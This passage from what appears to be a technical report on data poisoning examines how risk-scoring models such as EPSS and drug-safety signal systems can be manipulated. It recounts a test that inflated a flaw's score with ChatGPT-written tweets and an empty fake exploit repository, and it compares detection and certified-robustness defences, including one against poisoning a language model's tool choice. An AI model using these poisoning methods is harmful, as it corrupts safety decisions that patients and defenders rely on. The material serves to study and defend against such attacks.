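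In *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization*, Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2023) describe the third version of the system, which they built. It uses boosted decision trees, the same family as CatBoost, and 1,477 features for each flaw. Some of these features come from places where anyone can post. Three count recent mentions on Twitter, with no filtering of automated posts. Another records whether code to exploit the flaw exists on GitHub, a site for sharing software.

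In *Exploiting Trusted Systems*, Ikar (2024) picked an old flaw in an IBM product. The flaw had few mentions on Twitter and no exploit code on GitHub. Ikar posted ChatGPT-written tweets about it and created a GitHub project that was named as an exploit but held only one empty file. The flaw's published score then rose from 0.1 to 0.14, and its rank rose from the 41st percentile to the 51st.

Ikar calls the scores probabilities, but they are almost certainly percentages. In the data that Jacobs and colleagues analysed, only 7.3 percent of flaws had a probability of 0.088 or more. A flaw with a probability of 0.1 would therefore have been at about the 93rd percentile or higher, not the 41st. The estimated chance of exploitation seems to have risen from 0.1 percent to 0.14 percent.

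The small change produced a large jump in rank because most flaws have very low scores that lie close together. Ten percentiles would be about 19,000 places on the list of 192,035 flaws at the end of 2022. But the jump had little practical importance, because nobody would patch the flaw urgently at either rank. Jacobs and colleagues calculate that a company could catch about 82 percent of exploited flaws by patching only those that score 0.088 or more. Ikar's flaw would have needed a score about 60 times higher to reach that group.

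The test also had no comparison group. Ikar notes that the flaw's score had changed only once before, more than a year earlier, which makes coincidence unlikely, but it is impossible to tell which of the two tricks worked. The tweets may have had no effect, because it is unclear whether EPSS still used Twitter when Ikar ran the test. Cyentia, the research firm that had been collecting tweets about software flaws for EPSS, announced in *The Death of Infosec Twitter* in July 2023 that this community had collapsed. SC Media reported that the daily count had fallen from 1,272 tweets to 333. The empty GitHub project is the more likely cause, because Jacobs and colleagues found that published exploit code contributed more to the scores than any other category of feature.

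Ikar's test was evasion, not poisoning, because it did not change the model. The same fake activity could become poisoning if developers later train a new version on data that include it. The training data would then contain a flaw with an apparent exploit that nobody used, and the new version would give slightly less weight to exploit code on GitHub. One such flaw among some 200,000 would make no difference, but a campaign across many similar flaws would be much like the tweet attack that Suciu and colleagues simulated.

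The labels might be open to manipulation too. EPSS learns which flaws are being exploited from networks of sensors that detect attempted attacks. Jacobs and colleagues say they can't tell malicious attempts from those made by researchers or companies, though they believe researchers and companies account for a small share. In principle, someone could make an unimportant flaw look exploited by sending harmless exploit attempts to the sensors, though nobody appears to have tested this.

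Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerability Exploit Assessment Tool EPSS Exposed to Adversarial Attack* covered the experiment without quoting a response from the maintainers, who don't seem to have published one. The maintainers had already considered the risk, however. In their 2023 paper, Jacobs and colleagues acknowledge that someone could poison or manipulate inputs such as GitHub and Twitter. They had no evidence of such attacks in practice, thought that drawing on many separate sources would limit an attacker's influence, and left the question for later work. An exploit-predictor experiment by Octavian Suciu, a co-author of the paper, supports their point about separate sources, and Ikar's small result is consistent with it.

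Ikar's test is also the only one described here that reports a change in rank. The others count flipped labels, but an item can drop out of the top ten without its label changing. *Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy for Ranking Estimation* (Zhan, Tang and colleagues, 2025) studies rankings, but of simple counts that users disguise with random noise to protect their privacy. There, fake users can move an item most easily when its count is close to its neighbours'. Pushing an item down is more complicated than pushing it up, because the attacker has to raise the counts of the items below it. Both findings are consistent with the worked example for drug-safety scores, but neither shows how a learned model's ranking would behave.

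The version of EPSS that Ikar tested is no longer in use. Empirical Security (2026) announced the release of the fifth version in May 2026 and described it as a 23 percent improvement. No one seems to have published an attempt to repeat Ikar's test on it.

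## Telling tampering from honest error and from new hazards

The targeted attacks described above barely changed the models' overall performance, so an operator has to examine the records to find them. But incident data contain mistakes and gaps even when nobody has tampered with them, and some of these look much like an attack.

### How large the ordinary distortions are

Under-reporting is probably the largest source of honest error. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites an estimate that as many as 94 percent of adverse drug reactions go unreported. Even severe reactions often go unreported. In Canada, only 4 percent of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme over six years. At one Australian centre, by contrast, about 72 percent of 81 severe skin reactions were reported.

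Hospitals miss many of their own accidents too. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) searched hospitals' reporting and surveillance systems for harm events it had already identified. About half were missing, according to its report *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. TechTarget puts the missing share at 49 percent for events in October 2018, compared with 86 percent in a 2012 report. Hospitals often did not report the events they did record to outside bodies. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that federal or state rules required outside reports for 15 of 94 recorded events, and hospitals had sent five.

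Missing reports can distort a ranking when reporting is uneven, as with the gap between the Canadian and Australian figures. If nine in ten reports were missing for every product and every event, the proportional reporting ratio would stay about the same, because all four numbers in its table would shrink by about the same proportion. Under-reporting also makes attacks easier. In the worked example, an attacker had to file about as many false reports as there were genuine ones, so with fewer genuine reports, the attacker would need fewer false ones.

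Duplicates are less common. *Evaluation of cardiovascular toxicity of the atezolizumab and bevacizumab combination* left out 667,322 of VigiBase's 33,188,305 reports, about 2 percent, as suspected duplicates. But a low average can hide a large local effect. An analysis of US data had found a reporting odds ratio of 471 for niraparib, a cancer drug, and a rare lung disease, based on 16 reports. Schilder, Golembesky and colleagues (2023), in *Adverse event profiles of PARP inhibitors*, concluded that the 16 reports probably described one patient. (They work for GSK, which sells the drug.)

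Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, searched 20.7 million US drug reports for medicines linked to osteonecrosis (the death of bone tissue) outside the jaw. Tenofovir disoproxil, an HIV medicine that was the subject of mass litigation, had a reporting odds ratio of 157.9, and lawyers reported 84.5 percent of the cases. The ratio was only 6.33 among reports from health professionals, so reports prompted by the litigation had apparently inflated it about 25-fold.

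Misclassification was also common. Many reports used a code that covers osteonecrosis anywhere in the body. Of 33,964 candidate reports, 9,804 (29 percent) contained other signs, mostly mouth or dental complaints, that pointed to the jaw. Qi and colleagues started with 47 drugs that had a signal, and 20 failed the checks for jaw cases or for the type of reporter.

Masking had the opposite effect and lowered the ratios of other drugs, which rose about 2.35-fold when Qi and colleagues removed reports about the drugs that dominated the data. This may be unusual, because *Age-stratified safety signal mining of ADHD medications in pediatric populations* cites a general finding that important masking is uncommon in large databases and mainly affects rarely reported events. In that study, one drug made up 51.3 percent of the comparison group and could have hidden its own signals, but it still had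 no strong signal in a comparison with all children's reports.

Reports can also come too late. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reconstructed the case of rofecoxib, a painkiller that raised the risk of heart attacks. A European network of health records and insurance claims could have shown a signal of this risk in 2000 or 2001, about four years before spontaneous reports did. Doctors may not have suspected the drug, because heart attacks have many causes and the patients' own disease also raised their risk.

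These figures support the view that ordinary distortion does more damage overall than attacks are likely to. It inflated a real score 25-fold, while the six false reports in the worked example only doubled the score. But an analyst who knows about a lawsuit can correct for it, as Qi and colleagues did. Correcting for an attack is harder when nobody has a reason to suspect one. The search for either problem starts with the same checks for copied reports, bursts of reports and doubtful codes.

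### Matching near-duplicates

The simplest duplicate check looks for identical records, so it misses a copy with one changed date. Fuzzy matching allows small differences. It might count the letter changes needed to turn one drug name into another, which *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* lists as a common measure.

Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance*, describe a new version of vigiMatch, the program that searches VigiBase for duplicates. It compares reports in pairs:

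1. It skips any pair that doesn't share at least one drug and at least one broad category of event.
2. It adds points for details that match, and more points for rare ones. Two reports about an obscure drug get more points than two about paracetamol.
3. It subtracts points for details that conflict. Missing details don't count either way.
4. It compares all the dates in the two reports, including dates in the narratives, and gives partial credit for near matches.
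5. It flags the pair if the weighted total passes a threshold, unless the patients' age, sex and dates conflict on balance.

A doctor reviewed 100 pairs of drug reports that the new version had flagged and judged 54 of them to be real duplicates, compared with 41 of 100 for the older version. For vaccine reports, 92 of 100 flagged pairs were real duplicates. The new version found between 40 and 86 percent of known duplicates among drug reports, depending on the test set.

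The older version shows how a filter can mistake similar reports for duplicates. It would have removed 5,679 of one African country's 19,042 reports, yet none of the 15 flagged pairs that the doctor sampled was a duplicate. It used worldwide figures to judge how unusual a match was, so it overestimated this for drugs that were common in that country but rare elsewhere. Mass treatment campaigns made the problem worse, because they produce many genuine reports with similar patients, dates and symptoms. The new version uses each country's own figures and would have removed only 286 reports.

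Duplicate matching should catch an attacker who files the same story several times, but probably not one who gives each invented patient a different age, sex and set of dates.

Alparslan tested a much simpler check against the mislabelled copies described earlier. Before each prediction, it searches the labelled records for exact copies of the new record. It found every poisoned copy and raised an alarm for only 2 percent of records without an attack. But it would miss a poisoned record that resembled the target without matching it exactly. It would probably also raise more false alarms on coded incident reports, where exact duplicates are likely to be more common.

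### Bursts, shared origins and mismatched codes

A sudden rise in reports about one product is another warning sign. Suppose 10,000 products each get an average of four reports a month, and the reports arrive independently. Under the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for such counts, a given product has about a 0.09 percent chance of getting 12 or more reports in a month. About nine products would therefore reach 12 in an average month by chance, and publicity would push others that high. An attacker who filed one false report a month would stay well below that number.

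Checking where the reports come from can help. Isaac and Reno advise looking for outliers that consistently come from a few participants. The cause may still be innocent. For example, a hospital that treats an unusual group of patients will keep sending unusual reports.

The recorded source may also be wrong or missing. The US drug data have a code for reports from lawyers, but reports solicited by law firms can also arrive through consumers or manufacturers with the reporter's occupation left blank. Qi and colleagues therefore accepted a signal only if it also appeared among reports from health professionals and kept at least half of its original ratio, a rule that doesn't depend on the lawyer code. This would stop most campaigns by members of the public, unless they posed as doctors, but it would also discard the signal of a hazard that patients noticed before their doctors did.

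Another check compares the narrative with the coded fields. A language model can propose codes from the narrative and flag any report where they differ from the recorded ones. This might expose an insider who had coded a death as "outcome unknown". It is much less useful against an outsider who writes the narrative and fills in the fields, because a careful liar will make them agree. The check also needs a narrative. CDC and the FDA removed the narratives from foreign reports in VAERS at the request of European regulators, so people outside the agencies can't run this check on those reports.

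Even without narratives, codes can contradict each other. Qi and colleagues excluded 9,804 reports as probable jaw cases, 9,740 of them under a single rule that looked for the code without a location alongside a mouth, dental or jaw complaint. Nearly all such contradictions are presumably honest, and nobody seems to have measured how often a mismatch in incident data comes from tampering.

### Testing what each record does to the model

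The checks so far examine the reports themselves, but a defender can also measure how each report affects the model. Reject on Negative Impact (RONI), a method proposed for protecting spam filters, trains the model with and without a given record and compares the results on test data. It rejects the record if adding it lowers performance by an unusual amount. RONI makes sense against an attack meant to ruin a model but not against a targeted one. It is also slow, because the number of models to train grows with the number of records.

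Suciu and colleagues designed a variant called target-aware RONI, or tRONI, which starts with one item that the model is known to have got wrong. It draws small random sets of training records from which a model still learns the right answer for that item. It then adds the same suspect record to each set, retrains, and rejects the record if the answer becomes wrong too often. The sets have to be small, or a single record would make no visible difference.

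tRONI is therefore a tool for investigating a known mistake. If a dangerous infusion pump has dropped out of the top ten and nobody has noticed, there is no mistake to start from. It can also miss records that do little harm individually but change the answer together.

The micromodels method, first proposed for cleaning the data of network intrusion detectors, divides the training data into separate periods, trains a small model on each, and has all the models vote on every training record. Records that the majority rejects are treated as suspicious. The method relies on attacks usually being short, so that they corrupt only a few of the models. It also requires accurate dates on the records.

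Suciu and colleagues tested all three defences against their own attacks. In this table, the first figure is the share of successful attacks that the defence undid, and the second is the model's performance after the defence, relative to the unpoisoned model's.

| Model attacked | RONI | tRONI | Micromodels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-breach predictor | Took too long to run | 20% undone, 96% of performance | 55% undone, 91% of performance |
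| Exploit predictor | 0% undone, 97% of performance | 40% undone, 67% of performance | 0% undone, 33% of performance |
| Android malware detector | 0% undone, 98% of performance | 15% undone, 98% of performance | Rejected every training record |

Micromodels did best on the breach predictor, where many features describe changes over time. On the exploit predictor, as mentioned earlier, they wrongly flagged many genuine exploited flaws. This presumably explains why they corrected no predictions there, since a model trained on the remaining data would have had little evidence that any flaw was dangerous.

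On the exploit predictor, tRONI would help in about 2 of every 100 attempted attacks, because only 6 percent succeeded in the first place and it undid 40 percent of those. Using it would also reduce the model's performance by a third, and the original model was already weak.

These were hard tests because the attack discards any poisoned record that would noticeably harm the model by itself, so RONI and tRONI might do better against a careless attacker. But none of the three defences looks safe to run automatically on incident reports. Micromodels may be the easiest to try because reporting systems record when each report arrived, but an attacker who spread false reports over several years could corrupt most of the voting models.

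### Newer detectors

Much of the newer work on detection still uses images. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an expert has examined a few training images and confirmed which are clean and which are poisoned. A neural network trained on a separate set of images places similar images close together. The detector then compares each remaining image with the confirmed examples, giving more weight to the closest ones, and flags it if it looks more like the poisoned examples than the clean ones.

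In tests on 50,000 training images, 500 of them poisoned, SAGE found at least 480 of the poisoned images in every attack that didn't use a trigger. It discarded less than 2 percent of the data, so at least 48 percent of the discarded images were poisoned. But SAGE needs confirmed examples of the attack, and none are publicly known for risk models. A safety body could write false reports to use as examples, but the detector might then learn to find only similar attacks.

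Using only examples that seem clean is also risky. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86 percent of the poisoned images that had subtle changes and correct labels. In the same study, a single poisoned image among 100 supposedly clean ones made one detector do worse than random selection. The 86 percent may not carry over to incident reports, because a false report relies on a plausible story rather than invisible changes to pixels. But a false report in a supposedly clean reference set could probably still undermine a detector. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, concludes that most defences used during training remain largely ineffective against poisoned records that look statistically normal.

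A language model can easily describe the same invented event in fifty different ways, which weakens any check for similar wording. No published study seems to have tested a detector for machine-written incident reports. Even a detector that worked would flag honest reports that someone had tidied up with AI and miss false reports that a person had written.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a database holds 100,000 records, 50 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 90 percent of the poisoned records but also flags 1 percent of the genuine ones. It would flag 45 poisoned records and about 1,000 genuine ones, so only about 4 percent of its flags would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 2,200 genuine records.

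An analyst can improve the odds by combining detectors or by searching a smaller group of records.

| What the analyst does | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs one detector on all 100,000 records | 45 | 1,000 | 4% |
| Investigates only records that two independent detectors both flag | 41 | 10 | 80% |
| Runs one detector on the 506 reports about product A, six of them false | 5 | 5 | About 50% |

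The 80 percent figure is too optimistic because it was calculated as if the two detectors' errors were independent. If both look for unusual reports, both will tend to flag the same genuine but unusual ones. A check for bursts and a check of narratives against codes would probably have more independent errors than two checks for odd wording.

False reports are easier to find by looking at one product, because they make up a much larger share of its records than of the whole dataset. This suggests starting with scores that have recently changed or that depend on only a few reports, and then examining the records behind them. The sensitivity test described earlier can list these scores. Ten flagged reports are also few enough for someone to read properly. However, the search would have to include products whose scores have fallen, and if a score fell because reports were withheld, there would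 be nothing to flag.

VigiMatch shows how severe the problem can be in real data. Barrett and colleagues had the new version compare 20.5 billion random pairs of drug reports to collect 100 flagged pairs. It made only about one mistake for every 450 million comparisons, but 46 of the 100 flags were wrong because real duplicates are also extremely rare among all possible pairs.

### New hazards look like attacks

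If the safety body deletes a thousand falsely flagged records, it loses only 1 percent of the database, but that 1 percent is not a random sample. Many detectors look for records that are rare, clustered in time or unlike the rest, and the first true reports of a new hazard are often all three.

Suppose a new hazard has four genuine reports and the signal rule requires at least three. If a filter deleted 1 percent of records at random, at least three would almost certainly survive. If it deleted 40 percent of unusual reports, such as these, the chance of at least three surviving would be 0.6⁴ + 4 × 0.6³ × 0.4, or about 48 percent. The filter would then hide the hazard more often than not, even though its overall error rate might look low.

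This would be a serious loss, because spontaneous reports find a large share of drug hazards. *A stratification method based on clustering* cites an analysis of 228 drug safety communications, the FDA's public warnings. The agency's adverse event database was a basis for the initial signal in 87 of them, or 38 percent. An outlier filter would likely have flagged the 15 reports that led officials to suspend RotaShield, since they described the same unusual injury soon after the new vaccine came into use.

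Micromodels is particularly prone to mistaking new hazards for tampering. If a manufacturer changes a part and its pumps start failing in a new way, only the models trained on the latest periods will have such failures in their training data. The older models may outvote them and mark the genuine reports as suspicious. Suciu and colleagues didn't test this, but it follows from the assumption that anything brief is likely to be an attack.

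RONI could make a similar mistake. It accepts or rejects a record based on how it affects the model's performance on past test cases, so it could reject a report of a new hazard if training on that report made the model slightly worse at recognising old ones. Updating the test cases would help, but only after someone had recognised the new hazard.

The reports linked niraparib, but none of its close relatives, to a disease that affects about five women in a million. An analyst who saw only the score could reasonably have suspected a new side effect, a campaign against the drug or a duplicated case. Using a detector to select reports for human review is therefore much safer than using it to delete them.

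### What separates the cases in practice

Schilder and colleagues solved the niraparib puzzle by getting more detail. The public dashboard showed 14 reports rather than 16, and automated duplicate matching reduced them to six. They then requested those six under the US freedom of information law. All six had the same country, treatment dates, medical history, batch number and list of seven drugs. GSK's safety database held one matching case.

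Five of those six reports had come from other manufacturers, apparently because the patient had taken their drugs too. An analyst who counted senders would have thought that several companies had independently confirmed the same problem. Reports from separate senders are therefore weak evidence of separate events unless someone checks where each sender got its information.

Follow-up can also expose an invented event, because a real patient usually has a medical record and a real device has a serial number. VAERS and ASRS already follow up some reports. Producing hospital records for six invented patients is much harder than filling in six forms. But a failure to answer is weak evidence of fraud, since the reporter may be busy, afraid of an employer or no longer reachable.

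Following up on flags also takes a lot of time. If each of the 1,045 flags in the base-rate example took an hour, one analyst would need about six months and would spend most of it questioning honest people, some of whom might not report again.

Investigators can use independent data to check many reports at once. When VAERS shows a possible signal, CDC and the FDA investigate it in other systems, such as the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which are less affected by the limits of voluntary reporting. False reports to VAERS wouldn't create matching diagnoses in those systems, but a real hazard should appear in both if the second system covers enough people and records the event reliably.

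Qi and colleagues used drug databases from Canada and Japan in a similar way, because lawyers had solicited fewer reports there. The odds ratio for tenofovir was 6.24 in Canada and 10.5 in Japan, close to the 6.33 among US health professionals and nowhere near 157.9. The comparison could also support an unexpected signal. Asparaginase, a leukaemia medicine, still had a ratio of 7.14 when they compared it only with reports about other leukaemia patients, and the signal also appeared in Japan. (The Canadian figure for tenofovir is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from 2.00 to 19.4.)

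Small independent datasets may do little to show whether a pattern in incident reports is real. Tang and colleagues compared their drug-report results with the records of 105 breast cancer patients at one hospital. Lung inflammation was most common with the drug that also stood out for it in the US reports, but that drug's 12 percent rate came from only 50 patients. The team treated the hospital data as clinical context rather than validation.

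Independent data are also the best way to find reports that someone has withheld. Using the inspector general's method, an auditor could take harm events from medical records and check which ones each hospital had reported. A hospital that missed many events of every kind might just have a weak reporting system, but one that missed mainly those involving a particular surgeon or device would need to explain why.

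None of these checks proves intent, but a safety body can often correct a score without knowing it. Sixteen copies of one case should count once, whether someone filed them by mistake or on purpose. Intent matters more when the body decides what to do next, because a source that has deliberately filed one false report may have filed others that no detector has flagged.

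## Training models that a few records cannot move

A safety body that can't reliably separate false reports from honest ones can instead train its model so that a few records have little effect on it, whoever sent them. Statisticians have used such methods for more than half a century, mostly to protect their estimates from measurement errors and outliers. Attackers are harder to guard against because they can choose records that look ordinary.

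### Trimmed regression

Jagielski and colleagues, who poisoned the warfarin-dose model described earlier, also designed a defence for linear regression called TRIM:

1. Estimate how many records are poisoned, and subtract that from the total to get the number to keep.
2. Pick that many records at random and fit the model to them.
3. Use the model to predict the value for every record, including those left out.
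4. Keep the records with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the error on the kept records stops falling.

A record left out of one round can return in the next, and in the tests the process settled within a few dozen rounds. A false record does damage by pulling the model away from the genuine data, so harmful records tend to have large errors. Any false records that survive the trimming fit the pattern of the genuine ones closely and probably do little harm.

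The tests covered warfarin doses, loan interest rates and house prices, with invented records making up 4 to 20 percent of the training data. TRIM's average error stayed within 1 percent of that of a model trained on clean data. Older methods did far worse. The attack multiplied the house-price error of ridge regression, a standard method, by 60. Huber regression, which gives less weight to records with large errors, could produce larger errors than using no defence. It was designed for outliers, and these invented records resembled real ones.

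TRIM requires a rough estimate of how many records are poisoned, which a safety body rarely has. If the estimate is too low, some poisoned records stay in, and if it is too high, TRIM discards genuine ones. A body that set the estimate at 8 percent would lose 800 of every 10,000 reports even if nobody had attacked. TRIM would discard the reports that the model predicted worst, which would probably include reports of a new kind of failure.

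TRIM also assumes that genuine records outnumber poisoned ones. That is a safe assumption for a national database but not for each product in it. Suppose a model has a separate weight for each product, and an infusion pump has four genuine reports of severe failures and ten false reports of trivial ones. The model will fit the false reports better, so TRIM may drop the genuine ones because their errors are larger.

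The mathematical guarantee has a similar gap. If there is one poisoned record for every five genuine ones, the best possible trimmed model has an average error of at most 1.25 times the clean model's, but only on a subset containing 80 percent of the genuine records. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 20 percent, which could include every report about the pump. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) point out in *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks* that a limit on average error doesn't protect any individual prediction. Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM only against attacks on overall accuracy and left targeted attacks for later work.

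### Voting among separate groups

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) proposed a defence that protects individual predictions. A fixed rule converts the contents of each report into a number that determines which of, for example, 50 groups the report joins. The developer trains a separate model on each group, and the 50 models vote on each prediction.

Suppose 35 models rate the pump as high-risk and 15 rate it as low-risk. Each inserted report enters one group, so it can change at most one vote. Nine inserted reports could narrow the vote to 26 against 24, which would still rate the pump as high-risk, but a tenth could force a tie. A prediction's certificate is the number of changes it is certain to survive. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the data, the grouping rule and the training method.

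The certificate also covers withheld reports. If a manufacturer held back nine reports, a model trained on the complete data would still have rated the pump as high-risk. Altering or relabelling a report counts as two changes, because it is the same as removing one report and inserting another, possibly in a different group. The same vote is therefore safe against only four altered reports.

A certificate means that a few records couldn't have changed the prediction, but the prediction may still be wrong. The number of records it covers is smallest when the vote is close. A vote of 27 to 23, for example, is safe against only one inserted report. Products near the cutoff for investigation are likely to have close votes.

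Hammoudeh and Lowd extended the method to models that produce a number by taking the median of the groups' scores. Suppose a regulator investigates any product that scores above 60, and 40 of 51 models score the pump above 60. An attacker has to move 15 of those 40 scores to bring the median down to 60 or below, so the prediction is safe against up to 14 changes.

A place in a ranking is harder to guarantee because other products' scores can move too. But the pump is certain to stay in the top ten after a given number of changes if its score must stay above some level that at most nine other products could reach.

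The certificate depends on keeping the groups separate. *Fixed-Set Robustness in Programming by Example* (2026) applies the method to software that infers short programs from examples. It warns that one corrupted example could affect several groups if the developer draws shared building blocks from the data. A risk model could easily have the same flaw. If its features include a proportional reporting ratio calculated on the whole database, a single false report changes that feature in all 50 groups, and the certificate no longer holds.

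### What the certificates cost

More groups allow larger certificates in principle, because an attacker has to change about half the lead in votes. But each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories.

| Groups | Photographs per group | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Insertions or deletions that at least half of the test images survive |
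|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 56% | 70% | 9 |
| 250 | 200 | 35% | 56% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 50 | 23% | 45% | None, because the vote is right less than half the time |

Protection sacrifices much less accuracy if the attacker can change only the labels. Each model can then learn from all the photographs without their labels, and use only its own group's labels. With 1,000 groups, this method was 89 percent accurate, and at least half of the test images would still be classified correctly with 392 labels changed. It could suit a safety body that trusts its narratives but worries about a dishonest coder. It wouldn't help against false reports, because their narratives are false too.

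Incident data often come as tables, and Hammoudeh and Lowd mostly used tables in their tests. On one set of house prices and one of life expectancies, each with about 2,600 records, half of the predictions were guaranteed to stay within 15 percent of the true price or three years of the true life expectancy, even if an attacker had added 1 percent of the records, or about 26. The guarantee assumed that the attacker could not remove genuine records. Splitting the data into more groups reduced the share of accurate predictions by up to 28 percent. They note that researchers working with images can reduce this loss by using features learned from other data, an option less often available for tables.

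Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, trained a small language model to choose the right software tool for a request. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 groups of 100, trained a separate copy of the model on each group, and had the copies vote. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the vote pick a different tool. The vote was right 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the language model without this training. The guarantee is probably this large in large part because a model already trained on English text can learn something useful from 100 examples. It doesn't cover poisoning of the data used to train the original model.

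Running 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor raised the time per answer from 0.3 to 150 seconds. That is too slow for a chatbot but tolerable for a risk model. At that speed, one processor would need about a month to score the 18,000 reports that EASA received in 2024, and adding processors would shorten that time.

Voting can also help against attacks too large for any certificate to cover. In another experiment, Ghitu and Wicker let an attacker manipulate 10 percent of the data used to adjust a language model's answers. The attacker wanted the model to bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. The attacks worked up to 49 percent of the time on a single model but less than 6 percent of the time on a vote of 20 models. However, the experiment used existing attacks, and one designed to beat the vote might do better.

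### The same rule silences true reports

Officials suspended the RotaShield vaccine after 15 reports. If 15 true reports of a new hazard were distributed at random among 50 groups of training records, the chance of a given group receiving none would be (49/50)¹⁵, or about 74 percent, so about 37 groups would have no example of the hazard. Even if the models trained on the other groups could each learn to recognise the hazard from a single report, they would lose the vote by roughly 13 to 37. On average, about 36 reports would have to arrive before most groups had at least one.

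This assumes that a model can rate a hazard as severe only if its training data include an example of it. Models trained without an example may still rate a new hazard as severe if it resembles an old one, such as a different pump catching fire in a familiar way. The vote is most likely to miss hazards that are both rare and unlike any earlier ones, which are the most important for a reporting system to find.

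Better engineering can't entirely remove this problem. Fifteen doctors might report a real injury, or someone might invent the same 15 reports word for word. A training method that uses only the reports has the same data in both cases, so it can't ignore the false reports without also ignoring the true ones. It can do better only with other information, such as medical records or evidence of who sent each report.

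Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) propose a general version of this limit in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*. If even the most efficient learner needs n clean records to get a prediction right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned records in a dataset of N. The intuition is that once about one record in n is poisoned, any sample large enough to learn from will probably contain a poisoned record.

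They proved this for several simplified problems. In one of them, records about one item reveal nothing about any other, so a model can only memorise. A truly new hazard is a similar case. If one report in 10,000 concerns the hazard, a model needs about 10,000 reports to get one example of it. A database of 100,000 would then hold about ten true reports and could tolerate roughly ten poisoned ones. The conjecture gives only the rough scale, but it agrees with the worked example for drug-safety scores.

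The conjecture is about targeted attacks. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) points out that applying the same reasoning to attacks on a whole model may overstate the danger, because one set of poisoned records may not be able to spoil many predictions at once.

The conjecture also suggests that using models that learn from fewer examples would improve both sides of the trade-off. Wang and colleagues trained each group's model on altered copies of its images as well as the originals. This doubled the certificates on the photographs and tripled them on a set of road signs, with no loss of accuracy. For incident reports, a language model that already treats "thrombocytopenia" and "low platelet count" as synonyms would need fewer examples than one that treats them as unrelated codes.

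### Partial remedies

A safety body can also adopt simpler measures that offer no certificate. Each of them reduces one kind of error and adds another.

| Measure | Error it makes less likely | Error it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger regularisation or a simpler model | A few odd records change a score | The model misses unusual but real combinations of circumstances |
| A cap on each source's weight | One sender creates or hides a signal | The model underrates a hazard that one specialist centre sees first |
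| Features from independent sources | False reports alone decide a score | The score stays low for a hazard that only reporters have noticed |
| A sensitive screen beside a robust ranking | A rare hazard goes unread | Analysts spend time on false alarms |

**Regularisation and simpler models.** Limiting how closely a model fits its training data can probably help against a single record, as logistic regression's resistance to mislabelled copies suggests. It helps much less against many coordinated records. Ridge regression is regularised, yet it failed badly against Jagielski's attack.

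Strong regularisation can reduce the need to split the data. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculated how many labels an attacker would have to change inside each group, rather than assuming that one was always enough. With strongly regularised models, 10 groups gave the median photograph a certificate of 219 changed labels, while 1,000 groups gave 173. In some of their tests, a single model trained on all the data did better than any vote. The calculations are exact only for idealised, infinitely wide neural networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd found that splitting the data roughly halves the expected certificate for models that rely on the most similar past records, because the attacker then has to defeat only about half of the groups.

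Using fewer groups does not solve the problem of rare hazards. With ten groups, 15 true reports would reach about eight of them, but each of those eight would hold only one or two of the reports among a tenth of the database. A model that barely reacts to one or two changed labels will also barely react to one or two true reports, so the trade-off moves from the vote into the individual models.

Another option is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single record has much influence on the result. Its main purpose is to protect the privacy of the people in the data. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) cites work showing that it can also give statistical guarantees against poisoning in some limited settings. The noise would also make it harder for the model to learn from a true report that no other record supports.

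**Caps on a record or a source.** Capping each record's influence might help with models that compare a new case directly with past ones. Alparslan found that when one mislabelled copy flipped a prediction about banknotes, the copy held 64 percent of TabPFN's vote on average, so a cap would probably have prevented many of those errors. On an RNA dataset, the copy held only 20 percent and genuine records with the wrong label held 51 percent, so capping the copy alone might not have been enough.

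A cap on each source makes more sense for incident reports, because someone who can file one false report can usually file ten. The nearest tested equivalent seems to come from federated learning, where each participant sends an update to a shared model. *SoK* (2025), a survey of poisoning and its defences in federated learning, describes rules that take the median of the updates instead of the mean, so that a participant can't gain influence by sending an extreme one. These rules generally need most participants to be honest.

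A safety body could combine this idea with partition voting by putting all reports from the same sender in the same group. One sender could then change only one vote, however many reports it filed. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) shows that the certificate still holds for linked records, as long as no record can affect which group another joins. Grouping by a fixed sender identity would meet that condition.

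Limiting each sender's influence also limits honest senders who see many cases. If one children's hospital treats 12 of the 15 infants injured by a vaccine, its 12 reports would affect only one vote. Large manufacturers also forward reports from thousands of unconnected patients, so treating each manufacturer as a single source would discard most of the evidence. Applying the limit to each original reporter would be fairer, but an attacker can invent reporters, so the protection depends on how well their identities are verified.

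Isaac and Reno suggest training on randomly selected subsets of a very large group of contributors, which forces an attacker to submit more records. This helps less with rare hazards, because sampling also removes true reports. If a safety body used a random tenth of its reports, the sample would include, on average, less than one of six false reports, but only one or two of 15 true ones.

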